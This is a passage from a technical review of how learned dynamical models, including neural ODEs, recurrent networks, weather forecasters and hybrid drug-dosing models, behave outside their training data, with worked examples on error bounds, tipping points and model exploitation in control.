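E(T) = (e/L)(exp(LT) − 1).

*Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (Janvier, Salomon and Meunier, 2026) states this result for neural ODEs and notes that a model with a small e can still diverge from the true trajectory if its L is large. Forcing L to be small doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that is too smooth can't represent the dynamics correctly.

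With e = 0.01 and L = 1, the bound is 0.017 at T = 1, 1.47 at T = 5 and 220 at T = 10. If the state variables are of order 1, the prediction at T = 1 is reliable, but the bound at T = 5 is too loose to be useful. Reducing the bound at T = 10 to 1.47, which would still be too loose, would require a vector field about 150 times more accurate.

The bound describes the worst case, and the error in many systems stays far below it. Tsukamoto and Chung (2021), in *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability*, derived an exponential bound of the same form for a robot with a learned controller, and noted that it is no longer useful at long times. They then proved that if the control makes neighbouring trajectories converge, the error stays below a fixed ceiling, which is proportional to the learning error when there are no outside disturbances. Drug clearance limits error in a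 similar way. If a model of a drug with a clearance constant of 0.1 per hour has an error of 0.5 mg per hour, the gap obeys dE/dt = 0.5 − 0.1E and never exceeds 5 mg, because the body also clears the excess. In a chaotic system, neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially, so fast error growth is expected.

Even where L is favourable, the calculation needs a value for e that holds at every state and action the system meets. Records can provide this value only inside the training domain. For the line 1.5u, the error is at most 0.0625 at doses up to 0.5, and no number of measurements in that range would reveal the error of 3 at a dose of 2. A small measured error can therefore justify a simulation that stays within the data, but it gives no bound for a plan that leaves them. An optimised plan is also more likely than an ordinary one to pass through states and actions where a large error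 makes the plan look better than it is, so the average error on test data can understate the error along the plan.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contains a comparable result for decisions. It measures the model's error by δ, the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability of any event one step ahead. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the designer wants to rule out cases where one choice earns over 1 more in total reward than another in the model but over 1 less in reality. With δ = 0.01, this is guaranteed for effective horizons of up to 11 steps. Making δ ten times smaller extends the limit only to 33 steps. As before, δ is the maximum over all states and actions, including any that the data never covered.

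### Steering out of the box

A controller can leave the training domain without any long search for favourable errors. Ahmed, del Rio-Chanona and Mercangöz (2022), in *Learning Linear Representations of Nonlinear Dynamics Using Deep Learning*, demonstrated this on a small system with two state variables and one input:

dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁,

dx₂/dt = x₂ − x₁² + u.

Without control, x₁ decays slowly, while x₂ is unstable and moves away from zero. The task was to bring both to zero. Ahmed and colleagues trained a neural network to convert the two variables into three new ones that follow nearly linear equations, because linear systems are much easier to control. An exact conversion exists for this system, with x₁² as the third variable, so they could compare the learned model with an exact one.

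Ahmed and colleagues first trained the model on data covering a wide range. Starting from x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 5, the controller based on the learned model did as well as the one based on the exact solution, and much better than one based on the usual linear approximation around zero, which responded sluggishly. The system stayed within the range of the training data throughout. The learned equations still looked quite different from the exact ones. Ahmed and colleagues explain that many different models can fit equally well within the range of the data but need not agree outside it.

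They then repeated the exercise with data from a smaller box. The fit on a training trajectory looked as good as before. The system started inside the box, but the controller steered it outside, where the model was wrong, so the controller's actions were wrong too. The controller never brought x₂ to zero and did worse than the straight-line approximation.

The equations suggest why control tends to push a system far outside the training data. To hold x₂ at zero, the input has to cancel x₁², which is 25 at the start. Recordings made with small inputs wouldn't include an input that large. Many treatments also go beyond the recorded data, because an intervention is usually meant to produce a state that the system doesn't reach by itself.

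The natural remedy is to train on a wider range of states and inputs, but the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of variables. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that sampling every combination of d values per variable takes d^(n+m) samples for a system with n states and m inputs. With ten values each, their small system needs 1,000 samples, and the mouse tumour model, with five state variables and one dose, would need a million. Real systems usually occupy only a small part of this space, which reduces the data needed, but an optimiser may well choose actions that take the system out of that part.

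### Better in the model, worse in reality

Emonds and Koppe (2026), in *Learning Transferable Policies from Action-free Time Series Through Dynamical Embeddings*, tested model exploitation using models trained only on recordings of undisturbed systems. The training data contained no actions, so every action a policy could take was outside the training domain. A neuroscientist with many recordings of brain activity but few or none of stimulation is in a similar position.

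They began with Lorenz-63, a simplified model of atmospheric convection with three variables. It can settle into a steady rhythm or behave chaotically, depending on three parameters. They simulated 64 versions with different parameters, recorded 5,000 time steps of each with added noise, and fitted a single recurrent network to all 64. The versions shared most of the network's weights, and four numbers per version captured how it differed from the others.

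The recordings contained no actions, so Emonds and Koppe assumed that an action adds a chosen amount to the state just before the model takes its next step. A policy could directly change only two of the three variables but had to bring all three close to a target. The reward was the negative squared distance from the target, minus a penalty for the size of the action, so the best possible reward was zero.

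Emonds and Koppe used reinforcement learning to train policies entirely inside the learned models. They tried both a separate policy for each of the 64 systems and a single policy network for all of them, which the four numbers adjusted for each system. The shared network used 94% fewer weights overall. After training, they applied the policies to the true equations. They also tested model predictive control (MPC) with the same models, and two established methods, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC, which had learned by acting on the true systems. They ran the same comparison on double pendulums. The table shows the average rewards.

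| Method | Lorenz-63, in the model | Lorenz-63, true system | Pendulum, in the model | Pendulum, true system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared policy | −0.047 | −0.040 | −47.9 | −9.7 |
| Separate policies | −0.023 | −0.171 | −51.0 | −16.8 |
| MPC with the same models | −0.021 | −0.044 | −15.4 | −6.3 |
| DreamerV3 (learned on the true system) | −0.034 | −0.047 | −6.4 | −5.9 |
| TD-MPC (learned on the true system) | −40 | −0.033 | −3,547 | −27.9 |

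On Lorenz-63, the separate policies scored twice as well as the shared policy in the models but four times worse on the true system, so anyone choosing between them by their simulated scores would have chosen the wrong one. A model is exploitable when it produces this kind of reversal.

MPC, the shared policy and the separate policies all used the same learned models and the same kinds of action, and received the true state at every step. In reality, MPC and the shared policy scored about −0.04, while the separate policies scored −0.171. The models were therefore good enough for control, and the drop in performance depended on how closely the controller had adapted to their errors. Emonds and Koppe conclude that sharing weights prevents a policy from specialising in the mistakes of one model. Sharing may not explain the whole difference, because they also trained the shared policy with more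 random noise in the simulated states (0.05 against 0.03), which can make a policy less sensitive to model error.

Control also changed which parts of the model mattered. The network divides the state space into many regions, each with its own linear equations. Undisturbed trajectories typically visited about 50 of these regions, but under the shared policy the system spent 90% of its time in four or fewer. A model's average accuracy over the original recordings is weak evidence of its accuracy in those few regions.

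Emonds and Koppe also tested the shared policy on 64 new Lorenz systems with shifted parameters. For each system, they estimated the four numbers from a recording of the undisturbed system and left the policy unchanged. The reward on the true equations was −0.036, compared with −0.046 when they reused the numbers of a neighbouring system from the original set.

These tests are easier than a medical application in one important respect, because each action pushed the state directly, exactly as the model assumed. The model's only errors were therefore in the undisturbed dynamics. With a real drug or electrode, researchers also have to learn its effects, and recordings made without actions contain no information about them.

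The result was different for the double pendulum, which has two arms joined end to end. The task was to balance both upright by changing only their angular velocities. The team used 16 versions with different masses and lengths, and every method scored better on the true equations than in its model, often by a wide margin. Emonds and Koppe think this is because the true system supplies a physically possible state at every step, while errors accumulate in a model that runs on its own predictions. For example, a real frictionless pendulum conserves energy, but the energy of the learned one fluctuated more and more during the simulation. The model's errors seem to have made balancing harder than it really is, so the policies had little false reward to exploit.

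The direction of a model's errors therefore matters as well as their size, and an inaccurate model does not always overestimate how well the policies trained in it will perform. In the most extreme case in the table, TD-MPC on Lorenz-63, the model was wrong about the reward by a factor of more than a thousand, yet TD-MPC had the best real score of the five. The shared policy did better on the true pendulums than predicted but was still unreliable, balancing the arms in 49% of trials.

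## Can a model trained in one regime predict another?

Some systems have more than one lasting pattern of behaviour, and an intervention can move them from one to another. Recordings of one pattern usually don't determine the other, even when they are plentiful and accurate. The two known exceptions are models whose equations have the right form, which can predict the other pattern, and models trained on many related systems at once, which have had some success in recent work.

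### Two valleys and a ridge

The Duffing oscillator is a standard small example. It behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. The state consists of the position x and the velocity y, and with the constants that Göring and colleagues used, the equations are

dx/dt = y,

dy/dt = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³.

The force x − 0.1x³ is zero at x = 0, the top of the ridge, and at x ≈ ±3.16, the valley floors. Friction drains the ball's energy, so from almost any start it comes to rest on one of the valley floors. Each valley floor is an attractor, a state or pattern that the system settles into. Its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. A system with two or more attractors is multistable.

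An attractor can also be a pattern of movement. In the neuron described earlier, the resting voltage is an equilibrium and the firing rhythm is a repeating loop of states. A pulse of current can switch the cell from one to the other. Göring and colleagues think most complex systems in nature and society are multistable, and cite examples from neuroscience, ecology and climate science.

Suppose the left valley of the Duffing system stands for a disease and the right valley for health, and a treatment adds a steady push h to the force. If a doctor slowly raises h to 1, the ball's resting place moves from −3.16 to −2.42, and it returns to −3.16 when the treatment stops. Once h exceeds 1.22, the left valley disappears, and the ball rolls into the right one and stays there after the push ends. A parameter value like this, at which an attractor appears, vanishes or changes type, is called a tipping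 point, or bifurcation.

A treatment that only shifts a system within its present basin has to continue indefinitely, so many treatments aim to move the system into a better basin, after which they can stop. For instance, a defibrillator's shock ends one self-sustaining heart rhythm so that another can take over.

A model fitted in the left valley can miss the effect completely. The force is nearly linear close to the valley floor, and a model that uses this linear approximation predicts that a push of 1.3 moves the ball to −2.51. In the true system, the push moves the ball to 3.68, and the ball settles at 3.16 once the push stops. Someone relying on the model would miss a cure in this example, and would choose a push that causes the disease if the right valley were the diseased state.

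### Scoring long-term behaviour

Average squared error, the usual measure of a forecast, is a poor test of whether a model has the right attractors, because even a perfect model of a chaotic system soon departs from the recorded trajectory. Göring and colleagues therefore defined two other errors.

The statistical error compares the fraction of time that the real system and the model spend in each part of the state space. Both start from the same state and run for a long time, which gives a distribution for each. The error is the distance between these two distributions, added up over many starting states. It is large for a model that puts the ball in the wrong valley and small for one that stays on the right chaotic attractor, even if that model's state at a given moment differs from the real system's.

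The topological error is the share of starting states from which the model reaches the wrong kind of attractor. A starting state counts as correct only if the model's attractor lies close to the true one, its Lyapunov exponents (the rates at which neighbouring trajectories converge or separate) have the right signs, and the largest exponent is within 25% of its true value.

Göring and colleagues proved that when a model lacks one attractor, both errors are proportional to the size of the missing basin. The Duffing basins are mirror images, so a model that has learned only one valley has a topological error of about one half on a symmetric test region. Its error on new recordings from the valley it was trained on could still be close to zero.

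### When one trajectory is enough

Göring and colleagues' first theorem concerns methods such as SINDy, which build the vector field as a weighted sum of terms from a library. If the library contains every term in the true equations, a single trajectory from one basin is generally enough to determine the behaviour in every basin.

To sketch the proof, suppose two models from the library both reproduce the trajectory exactly. Their rates of change then agree at every point along it, so the difference between the models is a weighted sum of library terms that is zero all along the trajectory. If the only such sum is the one with all weights equal to zero, the two models are identical and agree everywhere, including in basins with no recorded data.

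The theorem requires that no other weighted sum of library terms is zero everywhere along the trajectory. A trajectory around the circle x² + y² = 1 fails this condition if the library contains 1, x² and y², because x² + y² − 1 is zero at every point on it. An analyst could add any multiple of that expression to the equations without changing the fit, but each choice would give different behaviour away from the circle. A system that sits still also fails, since x minus its constant value is always zero. Recordings of a patient in a stable condition therefore provide little information about the equations, while recordings of the patient settling after a disturbance provide much more. Göring and colleagues give a quick test of the condition, using a matrix built from the library terms at the data points.

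For the Duffing system, a library with terms up to third order can be fitted to data from one valley and recover both. The coefficients 1 and −0.1 fitted in the right-hand valley also determine the position and depth of the left-hand one. The two-valley structure depends on the cubic term, and without it the fitted model is correct only locally. For example, the quadratic that matches the force's value, slope and curvature at the right-hand valley floor has its ridge at 1.05 instead of 0 and no left-hand valley, so a ball that crossed the ridge would roll away for ever.

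The theorem also assumes exact data. Near a valley floor, a cubic and a quadratic differ so little that measurement noise can hide the difference, as it did with the line and the curve in the earlier dose example. Göring and colleagues add that polynomials are at best a convenient simplification for the climate or the brain, and that SINDy fails on many measured datasets from complex systems. A bad fit inside the training domain is a warning that terms are missing. Putting every imaginable term in the library doesn't solve the problem, because more than one model then fits the data.

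### When one basin leaves the other undetermined

The second theorem concerns flexible models, such as large neural networks, that can approximate any smooth vector field. It states that infinitely many vector fields reproduce the dynamics in one basin perfectly but are wrong in another by at least some fixed amount.

Göring and colleagues prove this by constructing such vector fields. They start with the true vector field and choose a small patch inside the second basin, away from its attractor. Inside the patch, they replace the true arrows with arrows that all lead to a new resting point, and they blend the two smoothly around the edge. The first basin is unchanged, so the altered system fits every possible recording from there with zero error. But in the second basin it has an attractor that the true system lacks. The new resting point can lie anywhere in the patch, so there are infinitely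 many altered systems. The proof assumes that trajectories in the second basin don't eventually pass from every region to every other. This is a mild condition, and a basin where everything comes to rest satisfies it.

The result holds however the model is trained, and more data from the first basin cannot help. But the result shows only that wrong models exist. A training method might still tend to find the right one, perhaps because it is biased toward simple functions, so experiments are needed to find out how trained networks behave.

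### Fifty trainings of each model

Göring and colleagues tested a recurrent network, a neural ODE and a reservoir computer on the Duffing system. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with fixed random connections that learns only its output weights. The team trained each kind of model 50 times on four trajectories from one valley, then started the models from a grid of 100 states covering both valleys.

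The models reproduced the training trajectories, but all three kinds failed to reproduce the other valley. Their size was not the cause, because the same architectures learned both valleys when trained on data from both, with statistical errors between 0.0014 and 0.0027. As the team trained recurrent networks on more data, the errors soon fell if the data came from both valleys but stayed high if it came from only one. The three kinds of model also failed on a system with two chaotic attractors, where SINDy with the correct library recovered both from a single trajectory.

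Part of the explanation is how training starts. With the small random weights that researchers normally use, an untrained recurrent network of this kind had a single resting point. Larger initial weights gave richer behaviour but made the networks almost impossible to train.

The remaining explanation comes from a retraining experiment. The team took 20 networks that already reproduced both valleys and trained each one further on data from only one valley, repeating this 20 times per network. The error in that valley hardly changed, but the error in the other rose about 20-fold, so the further training had moved the networks away from a correct solution.

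To see why, Göring and colleagues measured how the training error responds to small changes in the weights. The error was flat in about 182 independent directions with data from both valleys, and in about 311 with data from only one. The weights can drift in a flat direction without worsening the fit, and this drift can erase the second valley from the model. The same thing happened in a six-variable model of the atmosphere with two chaotic attractors. Later updates can therefore still damage a model trained on varied data. If a hospital kept retraining a model on its current patients, the model could lose what it had learned from an unusual group.

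Most published tests would not have revealed any of this. Göring and colleagues surveyed 59 papers on learning dynamical systems from data and found only three uses of multistable systems, compared with 29 of three-variable chaotic systems, which usually have a single attractor.

### Forecasting across a tipping point

In June 2026, Trede and colleagues, from the same research group, studied the related question of whether a model can predict what happens when a parameter of the system moves past a tipping point. This matters for treatment because many drugs work by changing a rate in the body.

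Like Emonds and Koppe, Trede and colleagues trained one network on a whole family of systems, giving each system a few numbers of its own, called features. In the simplest case, the weights for one system are w = w₀ + l·w₁, where all the systems share w₀ and w₁, and l is that system's feature. Earlier researchers had found that l often ends up tracking the physical parameter that varies between the systems, even when training never uses that parameter. Setting l to a new value should then give a new system. Trede and colleagues attribute the failure of such forecasts outside the training range to three differences between the models and physical systems.

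The first difference is that a parameter in a real system usually affects only a few interactions between variables, while l in the learned model affects nearly all of them. The Jacobian matrix records how strongly each variable's rate of change responds to each variable, and it determines whether a system near an equilibrium settles or escapes. In Lorenz-63, the heating parameter ρ changes just one entry of this matrix. The learned model's superfluous changes are too small to matter within the training range, but they grow in proportion to the distance from it and can eventually create a tipping point that the real system doesn't have. To limit these changes, Trede and colleagues use a sparsity constraint that restricts w₁ to a simple structure (a matrix of low rank) and penalises every non-zero weight in it, leaving w₀ free.

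The second difference is that a single feature controls both the position of an equilibrium and the behaviour around it, which vary separately in nature. In Lorenz-63, raising ρ from 5 to 35 multiplies the affected Jacobian entry by seven but the equilibrium's x-coordinate by only 2.9, and a model with one feature cannot match both changes. Trede and colleagues prove that if l grows fast enough to match the Jacobian, the equilibrium's position can grow only logarithmically or must level off, depending on the type of network, because the same weights determine both. The proof concerns very large parameter values, so it doesn't show how soon the mismatch becomes a problem.

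Giving each system several features doesn't solve the problem, because the data don't determine the extra features, which then cause errors outside the training range. Trede and colleagues instead use feature splitting, in which one feature controls only the weights that affect the Jacobian and a second controls only the constant terms that shift the vector field without altering the Jacobian.

The third difference affects only models that learn a flow operator. A parameter can have a simple effect on the vector field but a complicated effect on the flow operator. In the drug example, the clearance rate k appears in the vector field as −kq, but the one-hour flow operator multiplies the amount by e^(−k) = 1 − k + k²/2 − …. A model whose weights vary linearly with l can match 1 − k but not the higher-order terms.

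Neither remedy removes this error, but a formula can estimate where it becomes too large. If the model's Jacobian is A + lB, where A and B come from training, the estimated error is ½(A + lB − I)². Here I is the identity matrix, the Jacobian of a system that doesn't change. The reliable range is the values of l that keep the size of this error below a tolerance the user chooses. For the drug with a one-hour step, the estimate is ½k², so a tolerance of 0.02 allows clearance rates k up to 0.2 per hour. The true error at that rate is 0.019. Halving the time step doubles the range. The formula assumes that the model has learned the first-order part correctly, and it covers only the error caused by the time step, so it can rule out an extrapolation but can't guarantee that one is accurate.

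### The tests and their limits

Trede and colleagues tested the remedies on two systems without any data from the new regime, which is called zero-shot prediction. The table shows the set-ups.

| System | Parameter values in training | Behaviour in training | Parameter values tested | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-63 | ρ from 5 to 22.5 (16 values) | Settles at one of two equilibria | ρ from 22.5 to 35 (30 values) | Chaos, from about ρ = 24 |
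| Selkov model of sugar breakdown in cells | b from 0.8 to 1.1 (15 values) | Settles at an equilibrium | b from 0.3 to 0.8 (15 values) | Steady oscillation, then an equilibrium again |

On Lorenz-63, neural ODEs with the sparsity constraint reproduced the system's behaviour well into the chaotic range, while those without it failed at the transition. The constraint made the same difference for recurrent networks. At ρ = 29, a constrained network produced the chaotic attractor, while an unconstrained one settled at an equilibrium. On the Selkov model, networks with feature splitting predicted both the start and end of the oscillation. Ordinary networks with one or two features did significantly worse.

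Some of these predictions are easier than they sound. Selkov's equations, with the constants used here, oscillate for b between about 0.42 and 0.79, so the training range stopped just short of the first tipping point. The recordings also showed the system settling after a disturbance, and its swings die out about 45 times more slowly at b = 0.8 than at b = 1.1. Extending that trend predicts the onset of oscillation. Predicting the second tipping point, at 0.42, is the stronger result because it lies much further from the data. On Lorenz-63, the training trajectories started from a wide box of states that overlaps much of the region the chaotic attractor occupies at the new parameter values, so the training data already covered many of those states.

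The benefit of each remedy also depended on the system. On the Selkov model, feature splitting accounted for most of the improvement, and the sparsity constraint added no consistent benefit. On Lorenz-63, splitting alone did not stop the models from failing, and the two remedies together gave the lowest error. A user who doesn't know the true equations can't tell in advance which remedy is needed, so there is reason to apply both.

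To choose l for a new system, Trede and colleagues fitted a curve from the known parameter values to the learned features and extended it. Their network can be trained without the parameter values, but these tests required them for every training system and for the new one. The values are easy to get if the parameter is a machine setting, but may not be if it is a rate inside a patient's body.

The whole analysis also assumes that parameters enter the equations affinely, as in

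dx/dt = f₀(x) + p·f₁(x),

where p is the parameter. A clearance rate and an infection rate both fit this form, and so do many models in chemistry and ecology. If p appears only as p² or √p, the analysis still holds with the new quantity in place of p, but a parameter that appears in several forms at once causes difficulty. The half-saturation constant K in the Michaelis–Menten law, where the reaction rate is Vs/(K + s) for an amount s of substrate, is not affine and can't be made so by renaming it. Many drug effects follow curves of this shape. Trede and colleagues acknowledge that the affine and sparsity assumptions may not hold for every system.

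These results are consistent with the 2024 theorem, which concerns a flexible model trained on data from only one basin of one system. Trede and colleagues narrow the choice of model by adding assumptions about how parameters act and supplying data from many parameter values. A basin that exists at the same parameter values but that no recording entered remains as undetermined as before.

### Weather models without the strongest storms

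Tests on small simulated systems do not show how models of large real systems behave. Weather forecasting is a good test because the records are long and networks trained on them now match or beat conventional models on most standard scores. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest storms from the training data of one such network, FourCastNet, and tested whether it could forecast them. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

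FourCastNet is a learned flow operator for the atmosphere with a six-hour time step. Its training data covered 1979 to 2015. A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower, so to remove strong cyclones, the team deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. The team also prepared four other training sets and trained the network five times on each of the five sets, from different random starting weights. The 25 networks then forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which in these data have pressures below 970 hPa.

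| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Intensify fairly well, though somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed at random, strong storms kept | About the same as with complete data |
| Strong tropical storms removed everywhere | Intensification stalls; pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed in the western Pacific only | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
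| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

The second row shows that the smaller amount of data was not the problem. The third row tests extrapolation on all 20 Category 5 storms. The networks had learned from plenty of Category 1 and 2 storms but could not extend this to stronger ones. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the network predicted that it would weaken towards the range it was trained on. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every forecast from the five networks trained without strong storms showed it weakening at first, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days. Almost every forecast from the networks trained on the complete data took its pressure below 970 hPa.

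Nothing in the output indicated the failure. The networks trained without strong storms were as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of Category 5 storms. Five separately trained networks also agreed about Lee, so when models share a gap in their training data, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

The networks trained without the strong storms of one ocean did much better, apparently because they had been trained on similar storms in another. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, their forecasts matched those of the networks trained on complete data. Training on storms with equally low pressure was not enough, since even the data without strong tropical cyclones contained many such storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing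 moisture, and the networks could not generalize from one to the other. Whether a storm lies inside the training domain therefore depends on the whole state and the mechanism behind it. Checking that each variable stays within its recorded range would have missed the difference.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model, which needs relatively little computing power, because each training run took about a week on four processors. They expect the result to apply to other weather models that learn in the same way. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the team reached the same conclusion about transfer between regions by examining Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

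Newer models have improved on cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated three that produce a range of possible futures instead of one forecast. The best, FGN, forecast storm positions better than the European weather centre's physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but the peak winds it forecast were still too weak. FGN and GenCast, another of the three, had first learned from a historical dataset that understates cyclone winds, and later training on more realistic data did not remove the bias. Nobody had removed strong storms from these models' training data, so their success doesn't show that they can extrapolate.

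Evidence from record-breaking weather comes closer to testing that. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies. Learned models mostly did better than physics-based ones on extreme temperatures and cyclone paths. Physics-based models kept the advantage on records, which by definition exceed anything in the training data, and learned models underestimated both how often records are broken and by how much. The evidence on records is narrower, with one global evaluation and several case studies. Physics-based models also have errors, especially in how they approximate clouds and rain, but the equations of air motion they solve also hold for a storm stronger than any on record.

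## How much further does a model reach when known equations are built in?

Conservation of mass, like the equations of air motion, holds outside the data, even for a dose that nobody has ever given. Hybrid models build in such laws, so less of the model depends on the range of the data. How far a hybrid model can extrapolate depends on which known terms the designer keeps and whether they are right.

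### One drug with a learned correction

For the drug in the earlier examples, a hybrid model could be

dq/dt = u − kq + g(q),

where q is the amount in the body, u the infusion rate and g a neural network. The term u is conservation of mass: every milligram infused adds one milligram, at any dose. The term −kq is a rate law, and it extrapolates only as long as clearance stays proportional to the amount. The network g has no support outside its training data.

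Suppose the true clearance constant is 0.12 per hour, the designer uses k = 0.1, and the records cover amounts up to 100 mg. Training then gives g(q) = −0.02q, and the model is exact in that range. Suppose also that the network's output stays at −2 mg per hour above 100 mg, since many networks level off outside their data. If a doctor infuses 24 mg per hour, the true amount settles at 200 mg, while the hybrid model predicts 220 mg. A network that had learned the whole clearance term would fit the records equally well, but its clearance would level off at 12 mg per hour, so it would predict that the drug builds up without limit.

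A network can also predict the parameters of a known equation. *Deep compartment models* uses C = (D/V)e^(−kt), where C is the drug's concentration, D the dose, V the volume the drug spreads through, k the rate at which it is eliminated and t the time since the dose. The network predicts V and k from the patient's characteristics, so doubling the dose doubles the predicted concentration whatever the network's output. Such a model can extrapolate in dose and time if the drug follows the equation, but not to patients unlike those in training.

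*Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (2026) keeps the mass balances of a chemical reaction and learns only how strongly the reactive molecules consume the raw material. Past the end of the training data, the hybrid model kept following a detailed reference simulation, while purely data-driven models drifted away. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) keeps a neuron's known electrical currents and learns the missing ones. Its models generalized to kinds of stimulation absent from training.

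Known equations can also enter through the training data alone. Giacometti, Rocchi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Neural ODEs for Population Pharmacokinetics of Dalbavancin in Sparse Clinical Data*, had only 669 blood measurements from 218 patients taking the antibiotic dalbavancin. Training a neural ODE on these alone was mostly unstable, but training became workable when they started with curves simulated from a standard two-compartment equation and then used the real measurements. The final network isn't constrained to follow the equation, however, and the team tested it on other patients from the same hospital, not on new dosing schedules.

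### Networks outside their parameter range

Wang, Maddix and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems*, tested how well neural networks forecast without the known equations. For each of three simulated systems, they generated 6,000 time series with varying parameters and trained four kinds of network, including a neural ODE, to forecast the rest of a series from its beginning. They then tested the networks on parameter values outside the training range, normalising the data so that the measured values stayed in range. For comparison, they fitted the constants of the true equations to the start of each test series.

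| System and parameter | Training range | Test range | Error of the four networks, in range | Error of the four networks, out of range | Error of the fitted equations, in and out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing species, carrying capacity | 0 to 250 | 250 to 300 | 0.050 to 0.091 | 0.196 to 0.231 | 0.057, 0.054 |
| Neuron, speed of recovery | 1.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.057 to 0.163 | 0.402 to 0.738 | 0.059, 0.058 |
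| Epidemic, transmission rate | 0.45 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.45 | 1.04 to 1.25 | 3.20 to 4.23 | 0.89, 0.91 |

The best networks were about as good as the equations within the training range, but outside it every network's error at least doubled, and in the neuron model it rose four- to eightfold. The comparison favors the equations, which were exactly right and were refitted to every test series, so their constants were never extrapolated.

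Wang and colleagues also forecast real COVID-19 cases in US states a week ahead. No equations describe the spread of the disease exactly. For the week of 13 July 2020, their equation-based epidemic model had an average error of 818 infections, against 4,155 for the best network. The model's advantage was much smaller in the two later weeks they tested (514 against 559, and 600 against 728), and in all three weeks at least one network predicted deaths better.

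### New dosing schedules

The simplest learned model of a drug takes dose and time as ordinary inputs and predicts a concentration. *Adoption of Machine Learning in Pharmacometrics* argues that nobody can fully check that such a network uses these inputs as intended, and shows, with the blood thinner warfarin as an example, that the approach is unreliable. A neural ODE handles doses more naturally because each dose changes the state, and the learned equation determines how the state then evolves. Simulating a new schedule means applying the same operation at different times.

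Lu and colleagues tested this in 2021 on trial data for trastuzumab emtansine, a breast cancer drug given either weekly or every three weeks. They trained models on one schedule and tested them on the other. According to *From time-series deep learning to physics-constrained population pharmacokinetics* (Xu, Ruan and Jiang, 2026), the neural ODE predicted the new schedule better than an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), LightGBM (an ensemble of decision trees) and a standard population model, but the size of the advantage is not quantified.

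A later test was much less favourable. Maurel and colleagues used the published regimen model of Lu and colleagues to predict total exposure under new doses and schedules for simulated patients who had received 400 or 800 mg, with six blood samples each. The median error was 40.6%, and it varied widely between training runs. Maurel and colleagues' own neural model, which keeps the drug's state separate from the patient's characteristics, had an error of 10.9%. They think the older model fails because each dose also changes the part of its state that describes the patient.

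Standard equations of the right form, fitted to the same data, had an error of only 2.6%. Where only the size of the dose changed, scaling the patient's estimated exposure in proportion to the dose gave an error of 2.9%, because exposure to the simulated drug was exactly proportional to dose. Whether a neural ODE extrapolates to new schedules depends on how the dose enters the equation, not merely on its being a differential equation.

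*Performance of neural ordinary differential equations in a multiple dose pharmacometrics setting* recommends building in mass balance because it makes training easier. With suitable penalties, its models extrapolated over long times with low error, but the right penalty size varied by problem and had to be found by trial.

### Propofol for patients outside the data

Propofol is an anaesthetic, and the pumps that deliver it already use equations to work out the dose. Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, added learned corrections to such a model. Its main equation is

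dA₁/dt = −(k₁₀ + k₁₂ + k₁₃)A₁ + k₂₁A₂ + k₃₁A₃ + u + F + H·u.

Here A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the amounts of drug in the blood and well-supplied organs, in muscle and in fat, and the constants k set the rates of removal and exchange. The networks F and H depend on the state and the patient. F corrects the drug's natural movement, and H corrects the effect of the infusion u. Other networks correct the delay before the drug acts on the brain.

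The known part was a 1998 model fitted to 24 healthy adults. Meir and colleagues took the age, sex, weight and height of 12,155 hospital patients and simulated their responses with a newer model, based on about 1,000 people, which they treated as the truth. They trained the networks only on patients aged 60 or under with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or less. Each method then had to choose the dose per kilogram that would bring the concentration in the brain closest to a target.

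For new patients within the training range, a pure neural ODE chose the best doses. The hybrid did better for patients who were either over 60 or had a BMI above 30. For patients over 60 with a BMI above 30, the hybrid was still best, and the neural ODE did worse than even the uncorrected 1998 model. The usual check on held-out patients would therefore have favored the neural ODE, even though it did worst for this last group.

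The test extrapolated to new patients but not to larger doses per kilogram, because it used the same dose ranges as training. The hybrid also had two advantages. The 1998 model had been fitted to people aged up to 81, so the hybrid had some information about ages missing from the networks' data. The simulated body also had the same three-compartment form as the 1998 model, so the model's structure was right and only its constants were inaccurate.

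Meir and colleagues tested new actions on a simulated pendulum, with training torques from 10 to 12 and test torques from 12.5 to 13.5. Their hybrid model's built-in equations treated the pendulum as a point mass, although the simulated one was a solid cylinder. The hybrid had the lowest error at the new torques, and the point-mass equations alone had the highest. The design suited the problem because the hybrid multiplies its correction by the torque, and torque is also a multiplier in the true equations.

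Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that known mechanisms consistently improve extrapolation in drug models generally, but that the gains inside the training range are modest and several of the main results rest on simulated data. In the most extreme case they found, a model for the antibiotic vancomycin explained 99.9% of the variation in its test set, but the same equations had generated both the training and test curves.

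### Finding the equation from data

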